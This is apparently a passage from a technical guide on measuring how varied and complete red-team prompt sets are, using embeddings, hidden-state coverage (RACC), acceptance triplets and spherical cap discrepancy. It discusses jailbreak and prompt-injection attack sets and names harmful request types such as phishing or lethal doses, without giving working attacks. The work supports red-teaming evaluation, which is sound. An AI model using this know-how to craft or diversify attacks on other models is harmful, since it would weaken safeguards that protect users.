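Whether the embedding distance between a prompt and its translation is misleading depends on what the team is testing. In a map of prompts by Bhuiya and colleagues, multilingual prompts mostly fell in one region, where both a small and a large Llama 2 model scored poorly. Translating a request doesn't change the harm involved, so it adds nothing to coverage of harms. But if the target model's safeguards are weaker in that language, the translation tests a different weakness, and the distance partly reflects a real difference. The same applies to misspellings and encodings, which some red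 teams count as separate attack techniques.

### How much of this is word overlap?

Reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes one or two words, while paraphrasing it faithfully changes most of them. If embeddings only measured shared words, they would make both errors, placing a sentence too close to its reversal and too far from its paraphrase. In August 2026, Frias published an audit that is relevant to this explanation and overturned one of its own early conclusions.

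The audit examined software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts when the result crosses a fixed threshold. One such program, already in use, was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm only if the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them because their cosines ranged from 0.83 to almost 1. It also raised no alarm for 15 faithful rewrites.

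Embeddings did worse on changes of quantity and changes from "must" to "should" than on negation. Frias used AUROC to measure how often a faithful rewrite had a higher cosine similarity than a broken one. The AUROC was about 0.43 to 0.44 for negated instructions, a little below chance. It was at most 0.16 for changes of quantity, and for changes from "must" to "should" it was 0.00 on one set of texts and 0.125 on another. These small edits also matter for red-teaming, since a change of dose can turn a routine medical question into a dangerous one.

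Frias next compared reversals with faithful restatements for 20 original texts, under nine configurations of embedding models. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly took this as a main finding because it seemed to show that embeddings don't detect reversals. Then AI agents that Frias had set up to attack the audit's claims found a flaw in the comparison.

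The reversals shared far more words with the originals than the restatements did. The audit measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" in the drug instruction, which has 11 distinct words, leaves 10 shared words out of 12, an overlap of 0.83. A faithful restatement might read "Do not give the trial medicine to anyone complaining of a tight chest." It shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, 2 words out of 22, for an overlap of 0.09. Across the 180 comparisons, overlap averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements.

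Frias used 80 pairs to separate the effects of meaning and overlap. Each original text had versions that agreed with it and versions that contradicted it, and both kinds included high-overlap and low-overlap versions. At the same level of overlap, the contradicting version now moved the embedding further than the agreeing version in 29 of 36 comparisons.

If the embeddings carried no information about reversal, we would expect about 18 of 36. Meaning therefore does seem to affect the embeddings, but the difference in overlap had hidden this. Overlap generally had a larger effect. Cosine separated high-overlap from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in every configuration, compared with 0.44 to 0.82 for separating agreement from contradiction. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the two levels of overlap were very far apart. With a narrower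 gap, the AUROC for overlap fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

*Sentence Smith* independently supports this. Its paraphrases come from two collections. Those in the first reuse most of the original's words, while those in the second reuse far fewer. The model LaBSE scored 0.97 out of 1 on the first collection and 0.54 on the second, and the best model fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The original sentences also differ between the collections, but we would expect this drop if models tend to rate an edited near-copy as closer to the original than a paraphrase in new words.

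Cosine is still unsafe to use on a real prompt set, despite the corrected result, because nobody has matched the word overlap there. Reversals will usually be near-copies and restatements will often use new words, so the distances will look like those in the 180 comparisons. The corrected result does show that the choice of model matters. When word overlap was high and equal, the two best models separated complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the model in the deployed program was near chance on the 80 pairs overall.

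In the audit, the cosine threshold that best separated agreement from contradiction differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. A cap of one fixed size may therefore be too wide to separate near-copies and too narrow to include restatements.

All these numbers come from a small study, with only ten pairs per task for each combination of meaning and overlap. One language model generated the pairs in the style of short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. The 36 comparisons reuse the same texts and closely related models, so they are not independent.

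### Narrow cones and hubs

Some distortions come from anisotropy, the bunching of embeddings in a narrow cone. The high average cosines that Ren and colleagues found for some models are a sign of it. On pairs of random Reddit comments, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* found average cosines of 0.11 for all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.52 for the BGE model and 0.92 for DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences. These correspond to angles of about 84°, 59° and 23°. A 20° cap therefore covers a close neighbourhood for the first model but reaches almost as far as a typical unrelated comment for the third.

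A simplified model shows what this does to distances. Suppose that every embedding has a cosine of c with some shared direction u. We can then write each one as x_i = c·u + r_i, where r_i is perpendicular to u and has squared length 1 − c². The cosine of two texts is

x_i·x_j = c² + r_i·r_j.

If the r_i point in random directions, the average cosine is about c². When that average is 0.92, differences between the r_i can shift a cosine by at most about 0.08, so no cosine can fall below about 0.84. Every pair therefore looks close, but the order of each text's neighbours doesn't change because it depends only on the r_i.

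The order does change if c varies between texts. The average cosine between text i and the others is then roughly c_i times the mean of c, so a text with a large c_i, called a hub, is close to almost every other text. For the BGE model, a comment's cosine with the mean direction has a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of the comment's length, so long prompts are likely to become hubs.

To measure hubness, researchers list the k nearest neighbours of every point and count how many lists each point appears in. The average is always k, but the counts can be uneven. *GICDM* (2026) did this with k = 5 for a standard collection of images. Even with the least affected image model, the top 1% of points appeared in more than 20 lists on average, while 10% of the points appeared in none. The paper also found that hubness increases with dimension.

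Several earlier studies cited by *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that text embeddings also have hubs. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows that hubs near the centre of the data persist under cosine distance. It adds that texts tend to cluster by topic, which weakens the effect because the overall centre may lie outside every cluster. Hubs may still form near the centres of individual clusters.

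A hub in a prompt set can be the nearest prompt to hundreds of reference texts. Any score that assigns each text to its nearest prompt would then credit one long, generic prompt with much of the coverage. This isn't always an error, because a generic harmful request may resemble many specific ones. Rare subjects have the opposite problem. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that documents from a dense majority fill the neighbourhoods of minority documents, so searches rarely return the minority ones. The few texts about self-harm in a reference sample of ordinary chatbot traffic could disappear from neighbour lists in the same way.

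### The cost of training embeddings to notice edits

Training embedding models on near-copies with different meanings can reduce false closeness, but Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) found in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that it also makes the models worse at general search. They trained four models on questions and matching passages, with and without about 24,000 extra examples in which a small edit had changed a negation, a word order or a spatial relation. The extra examples reduced a standard measure of search quality by 8% to 9% for three small models and by 40% for a larger one. The models improved clearly on negation and spatial relations but less on word order.

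They give a geometric reason for the conflict. A search model has to keep a sentence close to the things it mentions. If a sentence mentions a and b, the unit vector closest to both on average is

(e(a) + e(b)) / ‖e(a) + e(b)‖,

where e(a) and e(b) are their embeddings. Addition ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector. Real models only approximate this sum and can separate the two sentences to some extent. But any distance that a model puts between sentences with the same content works against keeping related texts together. For a coverage measure, reducing false closeness in this way risks adding false distance.

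Some of the loss may come from how Ralev and colleagues built their examples. Each one presented a sentence as a match for itself and an edited copy as a mismatch, so a model could succeed by reacting to any change of wording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) instead matched each sentence with a version containing a hedge such as "probably". This training raised the score on a test of searches involving negation from 8% to 41%, where chance is 25%. The average score over 56 general benchmark datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, though the search score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 while classification improved.

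Adeola also trained a model to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than near-copies with a wrong fact, which raised its success rate from 0.4% to 29%. But the training made the embeddings worse at distinguishing pairs where one sentence implies the other from pairs that contradict each other. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the gap in average cosine between these two groups shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. The accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings to sort pairs into implied, contradictory or neither fell from 71% to 53%.

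Cao avoided much of this drawback by leaving the model unchanged and giving more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases. Weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy on a difficult three-choice negation test from 59% to 74%. In a separate test on simpler negations, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, while the correlation with human ratings of similarity fell by about one point. The original embedding can still be used to compare topics, with the reweighted version used only to detect negation.

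## Choosing, correcting and checking the embedding

No embedding captures every difference that matters for safety. A red team therefore has to decide which differences to measure, prepare its prompts so that the embedding reflects those differences, and check the distances on known examples before computing a coverage score.

### Choose the aspect, then the model

The same texts can look equally varied under one embedding model and very unequal under another. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present *emb-diversity*, free software that computes 22 measures of variety from any set of embeddings. They used it to compare 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions, under one embedding model that reflects meaning and another that reflects writing style.

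| Mean pairwise distance | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning model | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style model | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two groups are equally varied in meaning, but the human essays are about four times as spread out in style. (The rows can't be compared with each other because each model has its own scale.) A language model that writes red-team prompts could similarly cover many subjects in a single style, and an embedding model that measures meaning would not reveal this. So the team should first choose the aspect it cares about, which is usually topic, intent, style or technique.

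Topic is the easiest to measure because general-purpose embeddings mostly capture it. *RedTopic* applies a topic-embedding model to each prompt together with the target model's response. This helps when an attacker disguises a prompt's subject, but it makes the score depend on the responses as well as the prompts.

Intent is what the person wants, whatever cover story surrounds the request. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people write a one-sentence description of the intent behind each of 1,275 difficult prompts. Embedding such descriptions instead of the prompts would remove role play and long stories. But when two people described the same prompt, their sentences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.62, an angle of about 52°, so with a 20° cap they would usually count as different intents. Descriptions by the model Llama-3.1-8B had an average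 cosine similarity of 0.50 to the human ones. A newer model would probably do better, but if its description is wrong, the embedding will represent the wrong intent.

Style and technique are harder to isolate because the request itself affects the embedding. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two prompts that both ask for a satirical opinion piece but attack different groups. To compare only the style, they embed the goals of all the attacks in a batch and find a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, that spans those goal embeddings. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding φ that lies in this space:

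φ_style = φ − QQᵀφ.

The choice of measure changed which of their attackers looked more varied. An attacker rewarded for overall diversity scored 0.15 on overall diversity and 0.38 on style, while one rewarded for style diversity scored 0.14 and 0.48. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, and each attacker scored higher on the measure it was trained for, so the result is weak evidence of which attacker is better.

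The projection may also leave nothing to compare if a batch has more goals than the embedding has dimensions, because m unrelated goals can span m dimensions. It probably also removes much of the direction that all texts share, which alone would make the remaining parts look more varied.

### Names, goals and long prompts

A simpler way to measure technique is to mask the goal and any task-specific names before embedding the text, as *AutoPI* does. One of its benchmarks supplies a fixed template, which succeeded in 98 scenarios with injections that differed only in the goal. After masking, the mean distance between these injections was 0.00. Without masking, the different goals could have made one technique look like several.

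People can read a masked text and see what is missing, which makes masking easier to audit than a projection. Masking can still leave traces of the goal, for example when a prompt describes a target without naming it. A team that wants to measure coverage of harms should not mask the goals, because the goals are what it wants to measure.

Long prompts need separate treatment because most embedding models accept only a limited number of tokens and ignore the rest. If a jailbreak puts its request after a long story, the embedding may not reflect the request. A model with a longer limit avoids this but takes more compute. The software by Su and colleagues can instead split a text into chunks, embed each chunk and average the results, but this dilutes a request that fills only one chunk. To measure coverage of harms, it may be better to keep the chunk that contains the request as its own point.

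Prompts of very different lengths are also hard to compare fairly. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score just by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. Someone measuring a finished prompt set can't do that, but can compute the score separately for short, medium and long prompts.

### Centring and whitening

Many embedding models give all texts a large common component, which makes every pair look similar. Let μ be the mean embedding of a large reference sample and μ̂ = μ/‖μ‖ its direction. Ren and colleagues compare two ways to remove the common component from an embedding e:

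- Subtract the mean: e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖.
- Project out its direction: e′ = (e − (e·μ̂)μ̂) / ‖e − (e·μ̂)μ̂‖.

Projection is less sensitive to errors in the estimated mean, because an error along μ̂ changes the estimate's length but barely changes its direction.

Whitening goes further and equalises the variance in all directions. The covariance matrix of the reference sample has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, and the whitened coordinates are

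w_i = u_i·(e − μ) / √λ_i.

Each coordinate now has a variance of 1, so no direction dominates. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. Suppose that one direction reflects a prompt's subject and has a variance of 0.04, while another reflects incidental wording and has a variance of 0.0001. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, 0.2 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so incidental wording then affects the distance as much as the subject does.

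The usual remedy is to keep only the leading directions and divide by √(λ_i + ε), where the small constant ε limits the magnification. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) keeps 256 of 768 directions, which contain 99.7% of the variance. Under full whitening, the other 512 would supply two thirds of the average squared distance despite containing only 0.3% of the variance. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) also combines whitening with dimension reduction, to select varied training data. Discarding directions is risky here because a one-word edit can make a prompt dangerous, and some of the low-variance directions may be the ones that reflect such edits.

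Papers often justify these corrections by showing that they reduce cosine similarity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening substantially lowered pairwise similarity for all seven models it tested. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), which embeds transport research papers, the median cosine fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after the study subtracted the mean, removed the leading direction and rescaled each coordinate. But centring alone brings the average cosine close to zero for any set of points, so a lower cosine doesn't show that the distances have become more accurate.

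Performance on tasks is better evidence, and it favours the milder correction, projecting out the mean. Ren and colleagues tested five models, each on several hundred search, classification and other tasks. Full whitening lowered every model's average score, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points. Projecting out the mean changed the average score by −0.05 to +0.69 points, with the largest gains for the models with the longest means. These averages are over general tasks, so they don't show how the corrections affect the distinctions that matter for red-teaming. Still, a reasonable default is to project out the mean if its length is above about 0.5 and otherwise to leave the embeddings unchanged.

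Whichever correction a team uses, it should estimate μ and the λ_i once, from the reference sample, and apply the same values to every prompt set. Whitening each set with its own covariance would give every sufficiently large set the same variance in all directions, so a narrow set would look as broad as a varied one.

### Repeat with an unlike model

A ranking of prompt sets that holds under only one embedding model may reflect a quirk of that model. *AutoPI* compared attackers using two models, one with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy and one without. On one benchmark, a trained attacker called CtH had a mean distance of 0.52 under the instructed model, below the 0.61 of the study's own full method. Under the other model, CtH came first, with 0.67 against 0.62. Each figure is based on only eight injections, and the instruction may have made the two models measure different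 aspects. On the study's larger benchmark, the same adaptive attacker was the least varied under both models.

The second model should come from a different family. Rottach and colleagues trained a classifier on geometric properties of embeddings, such as their effective rank and average similarity. On unseen datasets, it was 66% accurate at identifying which of 27 models had produced the embeddings, compared with about 4% for guessing. Models from the same family were the most alike, regardless of size. Pairing a BGE model with a Qwen model would therefore be a stronger check than pairing two sizes of BGE. The models' scores are on different scales, so the team should compare how the models rank the prompt sets, not the raw scores. Agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because models from different families can share an error, as most do with negation.

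### Using the tested model's own hidden states

A red team with access to the tested model's internals can use the model's hidden states instead of a separate embedding model. Hidden states are the vectors the model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They reflect how the tested model itself represents the prompt, which an outside embedding can only approximate.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, build a coverage measure this way:

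1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm, as a calibration set.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden state h(x) of each prompt x at a middle layer. The paper repeats this for four of the 32 layers and averages the resulting scores.
3. Subtract the calibration mean μ₀ and find the 64 principal components v₁, …, v₆₄, the perpendicular directions along which the calibration prompts vary most.
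4. For each prompt in the set under test, compute its activation along each direction, f_j(x) = v_j·(h(x) − μ₀).
5. Compute six coverage criteria from these activations.

Three of the criteria treat each direction separately: the share of directions along which some prompt has an activation above 5, the share that rank among the two strongest for some prompt, and the share of ten intensity bands that the prompts reach, averaged over directions. The other three concern combinations. *RACC* sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, then counts the clusters that the test prompts fall in, the clusters with a test prompt unusually far from the centre, and the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together. The published formula omits the absolute value of f_j, but the thresholds should apply to it because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

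To test the measure, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a base set and recorded how much the average of the six criteria rose. They compared this with older criteria that count individual active neurons. The figures are averages over three models of about 7 billion parameters each, on two collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
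|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Benign prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Benign prompts barely raise RACC but greatly inflate the neuron criteria. RACC also increases with the range of harms. A set of 100 prompts from ten categories scored 52% higher on RACC than 100 from two, but only 1% higher on the neuron score. In another test, half of the prompts in the SorryBench pool were rewordings or benign. When Wei and colleagues used RACC to pick half of the pool, 70% of the picks were useful, compared with about 50% for a random pick and 25% for the neuron criteria.

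Other results are weaker. On ORBench, rewordings raised coverage by about 60% as much as new harmful prompts did, so the false distance between rewordings persists inside the model. The evidence for the response to jailbreaks is also less certain than the averages suggest. For the model Vicuna on SorryBench, ordinary harmful prompts raised the three single-direction criteria at least as much as jailbreaks did at every threshold setting tested, contrary to the paper's text. Fixed thresholds also don't suit every model. For Qwen, the base set already activated nearly all directions and all pairs, so two of the six criteria had almost no room to rise. The paper offers a variant that sets the thresholds from the calibration data.

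A high-scoring prompt isn't necessarily dangerous. The prompt that added most to the pair criterion was a harmless question about how the chatbot protects user data from hackers.

RACC's main limit is that it measures coverage only along directions in which the calibration prompts vary. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm, prompt sets from two other categories scored 25% lower than sets of the same size from the original two. Prompts that use a new type of attack could similarly score as poor coverage, or not affect the score at all. The method also needs hidden states, which companies don't provide for closed models, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its scores for different target models can't be compared, because each model has its own directions.

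### An acceptance test

Before trusting any coverage score, a team should check that its embedding ranks known examples correctly by similarity. It can do this with triplets, each containing an original prompt, a text that should be close to it and a text that should be far from it. The embedding ranks a triplet correctly if the original prompt has a higher cosine similarity to the text that should be close than to the one that should be far.

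Which texts should be close depends on the chosen aspect. The two satirical opinion pieces from Beutel and colleagues should be close if the team is measuring technique and far apart if it is measuring which groups the prompts attack. The test should include cases that embeddings tend to get wrong, so some of the far texts should be small edits of the original that change the risk, and some of the close texts should be rewordings that share few words with it. At least two people should agree on each label. The triplets must be separate from any examples the team used to choose a model or a correction.

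In this invented example, the team is measuring coverage of harms.

| Original request | Should be close | Cosine | Should be far | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | Same request, reworded | 0.91 | Write a warning about phishing | 0.78 |
| Ask for a drug's safe dose | Same question, reworded | 0.80 | Ask for its lethal dose | 0.95 |
| Insult a colleague's religion | Same request, misspelled | 0.85 | Explain the religion's customs | 0.72 |
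| Break into a neighbour's house | Same request inside a story | 0.62 | Get into one's own house without a key | 0.55 |
| Forge a doctor's note | Same request in Spanish | 0.74 | Ask a doctor for a note | 0.69 |

The embedding ranks four of the five triplets correctly. It misranks the triplet in which a small edit turns a safe question into a dangerous one.

Ranking within triplets is enough for a score that depends only on which prompt is nearest. A cap of fixed size needs more, because the same cutoff has to work for every prompt. We can test this by comparing each of the five close pairs with each of the five far pairs. The close pair has the higher cosine in 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 16 of the 25 comparisons, or only 64%. For example, a cap that includes every text with a cosine of at least 0.75 contains three of the five close texts and two of the five far ones.

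There doesn't appear to be an accepted pass mark, so any figure is a judgement. A reasonable mark is 90% correct on at least 100 triplets of each kind, and the same for the pooled comparison if the score uses caps. With 90 correct out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the true rate is very likely above 80%. Each kind of triplet has to pass separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, an embedding that ranks 98 of 100 changes of subject correctly but only 60 of 100 small edits would average 79%.

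A second check uses whole prompt sets, as Wei and colleagues did. The coverage score should rise when the team adds prompts on new harms and hardly change when it adds rewordings. The added prompts shouldn't be more varied among themselves than the existing ones, because that variety can also raise the score. When Su and colleagues mixed 1,000 lines of text from one, two, three and then four sources, the mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.917, 0.941 and 0.952. Part of that rise came from adding more varied material, since the last source, YouTube text, scored 0.936 by itself, higher than the mixture of two sources.

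Many general-purpose embeddings will probably fail on small edits. The team can then try another model or correction and repeat the test with fresh triplets. If no embedding passes the whole test, the team can still use one for the distinctions it captures, such as changes of subject, and claim coverage only of those. For the rest, it can list the edits that matter, such as changing a safe dose to a lethal one, and count how many of them the prompts include.

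## Measuring evenness: spherical cap discrepancy

Once an embedding passes its acceptance test, a team can check whether its prompts are spread in the right proportions. If a cap holds 30% of the prompts but only 10% of the target distribution, the prompt set exceeds the target there by 20 percentage points. Cap discrepancy combines these differences over every cap on the sphere. The classical theory uses the uniform distribution as the target, which suits text poorly, but nearly all of the theory still applies when a reference sample is used instead.

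### The worst cap and the typical cap

For a cap C, let p(C) be the share of the prompts inside it and a(C) its share of the sphere's area. The worst-case discrepancy is the largest value of |p(C) − a(C)| over all caps. It asks whether any cap is badly over- or under-filled. The mean-square discrepancy D asks how far off a typical cap is. Brauchart and Dick (2011), in *A Simple Proof of Stolarsky's Invariance Principle*, define it by

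D² = ∫₋₁¹ [average over all centres z of (p(C) − a(C))²] dt,

where C is the cap of all points whose cosine with z is at least t. The number t is the cap's height. Heights span an interval of length 2, so D²/2 is the mean squared difference for a cap with a random centre and height. Papers call both quantities "spherical cap discrepancy", so anyone who quotes a figure should say which one it is.

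The worst-case version is easier to explain but of little use for embeddings, because it is hard to compute in high dimensions. Heitsch and Henrion (2020), in *An enumerative formula for the spherical cap discrepancy*, give an exact formula that checks subsets of the points. They ran it on up to 2,000 points on the ordinary sphere, but on only 100 on S⁵. For the related problem of finding the cap that best separates two samples, Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, note that the running time grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension, unless P = NP.

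Even a fast algorithm would not help with small prompt sets. In 768 dimensions, up to 768 linearly independent prompts all lie on the edge of some cap smaller than a hemisphere. That cap holds every prompt but less than half of the area, so the worst-case discrepancy is above 0.5 however well the team chose the prompts. If the team instead compares 300 prompts with a reference sample of 400 texts, all linearly independent, some cap contains every prompt and no reference text, which gives the maximum discrepancy of 1.

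### Stolarsky's invariance principle

The mean-square version looks harder to compute because it involves infinitely many caps, but an identity that Kenneth Stolarsky proved in 1973 reduces it to a sum over pairs of points. The mean distance between the points, plus a constant times the squared discrepancy, equals the mean distance between two uniformly random points:

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + D²/C_d = I_d.

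Here I_d is the mean distance under the uniform distribution on S^d, and C_d is a constant that depends only on the dimension. It equals 1/4 on the ordinary sphere and is close to 1/√(2πd) when d is large. The double sum includes each point's zero distance to itself. The shortfall is I_d minus the mean distance between the points, so D² = C_d × shortfall. Since I_d is fixed, points that are further apart on average have a lower discrepancy.

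The reason is that the distance between two points measures how often a random cap separates them. A cap with centre z and height t contains exactly one of x and y when t falls between x·z and y·z. That interval has length |(x − y)·z|, and by symmetry its average over all centres depends only on the length of x − y. The chance that a random cap separates x from y is therefore proportional to their distance, with constant C_d.

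Now fix one cap, with share p of the points and share a of the area. If we draw two points from the set, with replacement, the cap separates them with probability 2p(1 − p). For two uniformly random points the probability is 2a(1 − a), and for one of each it is p(1 − a) + a(1 − p). A little algebra gives

2[p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)] − 2p(1 − p) − 2a(1 − a) = 2(p − a)².

Averaging over random caps turns each probability on the left into C_d times a mean distance, and the right side into D². A uniformly random point is on average I_d away from any fixed point, so the left side becomes C_d × (2I_d − m − I_d), where m is the mean distance within the set. This simplifies to C_d × (I_d − m), which is C_d times the shortfall.

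For 10,000 prompts, the sum has about 50 million distinct pairs, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Some papers scale the identity differently. Skriganov (2023), in *Spherical Functions and Stolarsky's Invariance Principle*, counts points instead of taking their share of the total, which makes the squared discrepancy N² times as large.

### Examples on the ordinary sphere

On the ordinary sphere S², the mean distance between two uniformly random points is 4/3. Two opposite points have four ordered pairs, with distances 0, 0, 2 and 2, so their mean distance is 1 and the shortfall is 0.333. In an octahedron, each corner is at distance 0 from itself, √2 from four others and 2 from the last, so the mean is 1.276 and the shortfall is 0.057. The typical gap in the table is the root-mean-square difference between a cap's share of the points and its share of the area. The last column divides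 each shortfall by the average shortfall for the same number of random points.

| Points | Mean distance | Shortfall | Typical gap | Relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite points | 1.000 | 0.333 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.225 | 0.109 | 12% | 0.33 |
| Octahedron | 1.276 | 0.057 | 8% | 0.26 |
| Six random points, on average | 1.111 | 0.222 | 17% | 1 |
| Six copies of one point | 0 | 1.333 | 41% | 6 |

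Leaving out the self-pairs would make the calculation wrong. The octahedron's mean distance would rise to 1.531, above the uniform value, and its shortfall would be negative.

Adding prompts can make the score worse. Suppose a red team starts with the octahedron and then adds six copies of one corner, as it might by rewording one attack six times. The 12 points still reach every place the original six did, but the shortfall rises from 0.057 to 0.376, which is worse than for two opposite points. Discrepancy measures proportions, so it penalises crowding as well as gaps. This is useful if the prompts are meant to represent a distribution. If the aim is only to reach every region, it is better to remove near-duplicates before computing the score so that they don't make it worse.

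### The limit on evenness

For N independent random points, the average of D² is exactly C_d·I_d/N. The N self-pairs contribute nothing to the mean distance and every other pair contributes I_d on average, so the expected shortfall is I_d/N. The discrepancy of random points therefore shrinks like N^(−1/2). A carefully arranged set can do better, but J. Beck proved that every set of N points satisfies

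D ≥ c_d · N^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)),

where c_d > 0 depends only on the dimension. Some arrangements achieve this rate, so nobody can improve the exponent.

Bilyk and Brauchart (2025), in *On the Lower Bounds for the Spherical Cap Discrepancy*, give an elementary proof. If two points have cosine u, their distance is

√2·√(1 − u) = √2·(1 − u/2 − u²/8 − u³/16 − …).

Let A_m be the average of u^m over all pairs in the set, including self-pairs, and U_m its average under the uniform distribution. Substituting the series into Stolarsky's identity gives

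shortfall = √2·[(A₁ − U₁)/2 + (A₂ − U₂)/8 + (A₃ − U₃)/16 + …].

No bracket (A_m − U_m) is negative, so dropping terms gives a lower bound. (In a spherical t-design the first t brackets are zero.) For even m, every u^m is at least zero and the N self-pairs contribute 1 each, so A_m is at least N/N² = 1/N. U_m shrinks like m^(−d/2), so once m exceeds some constant multiple of N^(2/d), U_m is below 1/(2N) and the bracket is at least 1/(2N). The coefficients of these terms add up to a constant multiple of N^(−1/d). Multiplying that sum by 1/(2N) shows that the shortfall is at least a constant times N^(−1 − 1/d), and taking the square root gives Beck's bound.

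On the ordinary sphere, where d = 2, the extra factor N^(−1/(2d)) is 0.1 for 10,000 points, which is a large improvement. With d = 16, close to the effective dimensions that Barman and colleagues measured for text, it is 0.75. In 768 dimensions, d is 767, so the rate's exponent is −0.5007 and the factor is 0.994. Constants aside, the best possible rate then improves on random sampling by only 0.6% at 10,000 prompts.

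The constants leave some room to do better than random points. For 10,000 points in 768 dimensions, a sharper inequality from the same paper implies that D² is at least 31% of its average for random points, so D is at least 56% of the random level. The 1,536 points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere get close to that 31%, with about 34% of the average D² for 1,536 random points. But no red team could write prompts that land in such positions, and there would be little reason to try.

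### Raw scores in high dimensions

In 768 dimensions, discrepancy can be low even when prompts are not evenly spread. A single prompt has a D² of about 0.020, compared with 0.333 for a single point on the ordinary sphere and 0.027 for the vertices of a tetrahedron. *Spherical Cap $L_2$ Discrepancy* (Brauchart, Dick and Pillichshammer, 2026) attributes this to the concentration of area near the equator. Most caps contain almost none of the sphere or almost all of it, and a single point usually falls outside the small caps and inside the large ones, as an even spread would. Only caps very close to a hemisphere can provide much information about the points.

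The usual baseline is the discrepancy of an empty set, which counts the share of points in every cap as zero. It doesn't help, because a single prompt in 768 dimensions already brings the discrepancy about 86% below it. The paper proposes rescaled versions with more sensible baselines, but they multiply every set's squared discrepancy by the same constant, so they rank prompt sets in the same order. The simplest remedy is to divide the shortfall by I_d/N, as in the last column of the table. Random points then score 1 on average, and N copies of one prompt score N.

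The ratio also shows how poorly the uniform target suits text. The first term of the series implies that the shortfall is at least ‖μ‖²/√2, where μ is the mean of the prompt embeddings. For 10,000 prompts, the shortfall would be at least 180 times the random average if their mean were as long as the shortest that Ren and colleagues measured, and at least 3,700 times if it were as long as the longest. Nearly all of that shortfall would probably come from the embedding model rather than the red team's choices.

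### Comparing with a reference sample

The argument about separating two points works for any target, because only its last step assumed that the second distribution was uniform. Let X and X′ be random prompts from the set, and Y and Y′ random texts from the target. The same algebra shows that the mean-square cap discrepancy between the two distributions is C_d times

E = 2·mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖.

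Statisticians call E the energy distance, although some use that name for its square root. Gerber and colleagues prove the matching result for ordinary space, with flat cuts in place of caps. E is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is large when prompts are further from the reference texts than members of each group are from one another. If the team has chosen category weights for its target, it can draw the reference sample with those weights without changing the formula.

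Subtracting the same mean from every embedding doesn't change E, because E depends only on differences between vectors. Rescaling the centered vectors to length 1 or whitening them does change E, so a team should state which correction it used.

As Stone (2026) notes in *PTED*, a paper on software for this test, the raw value has no natural scale. A value of 0.02 might be far more than chance would produce for one pair of samples and entirely ordinary for another. Resampling supplies the missing scale:

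1. Compute E from the prompts and the reference sample, leaving out self-pairs so that the average is zero when the two distributions are the same.
2. Pool all the texts and shuffle the labels "prompt" and "reference", keeping the size of each group.
3. Recompute E from the shuffled labels. The distances don't change, so the program can reuse them.
4. Repeat B times, for example with B = 999. The resulting values form the null range, which shows what E looks like when the labels mean nothing.
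5. Count the k shuffled values that are at least as large as the original E. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, describes the usual rule, which is to reject the hypothesis of equal distributions if E is above a chosen quantile of the null range, such as the 95th percentile.

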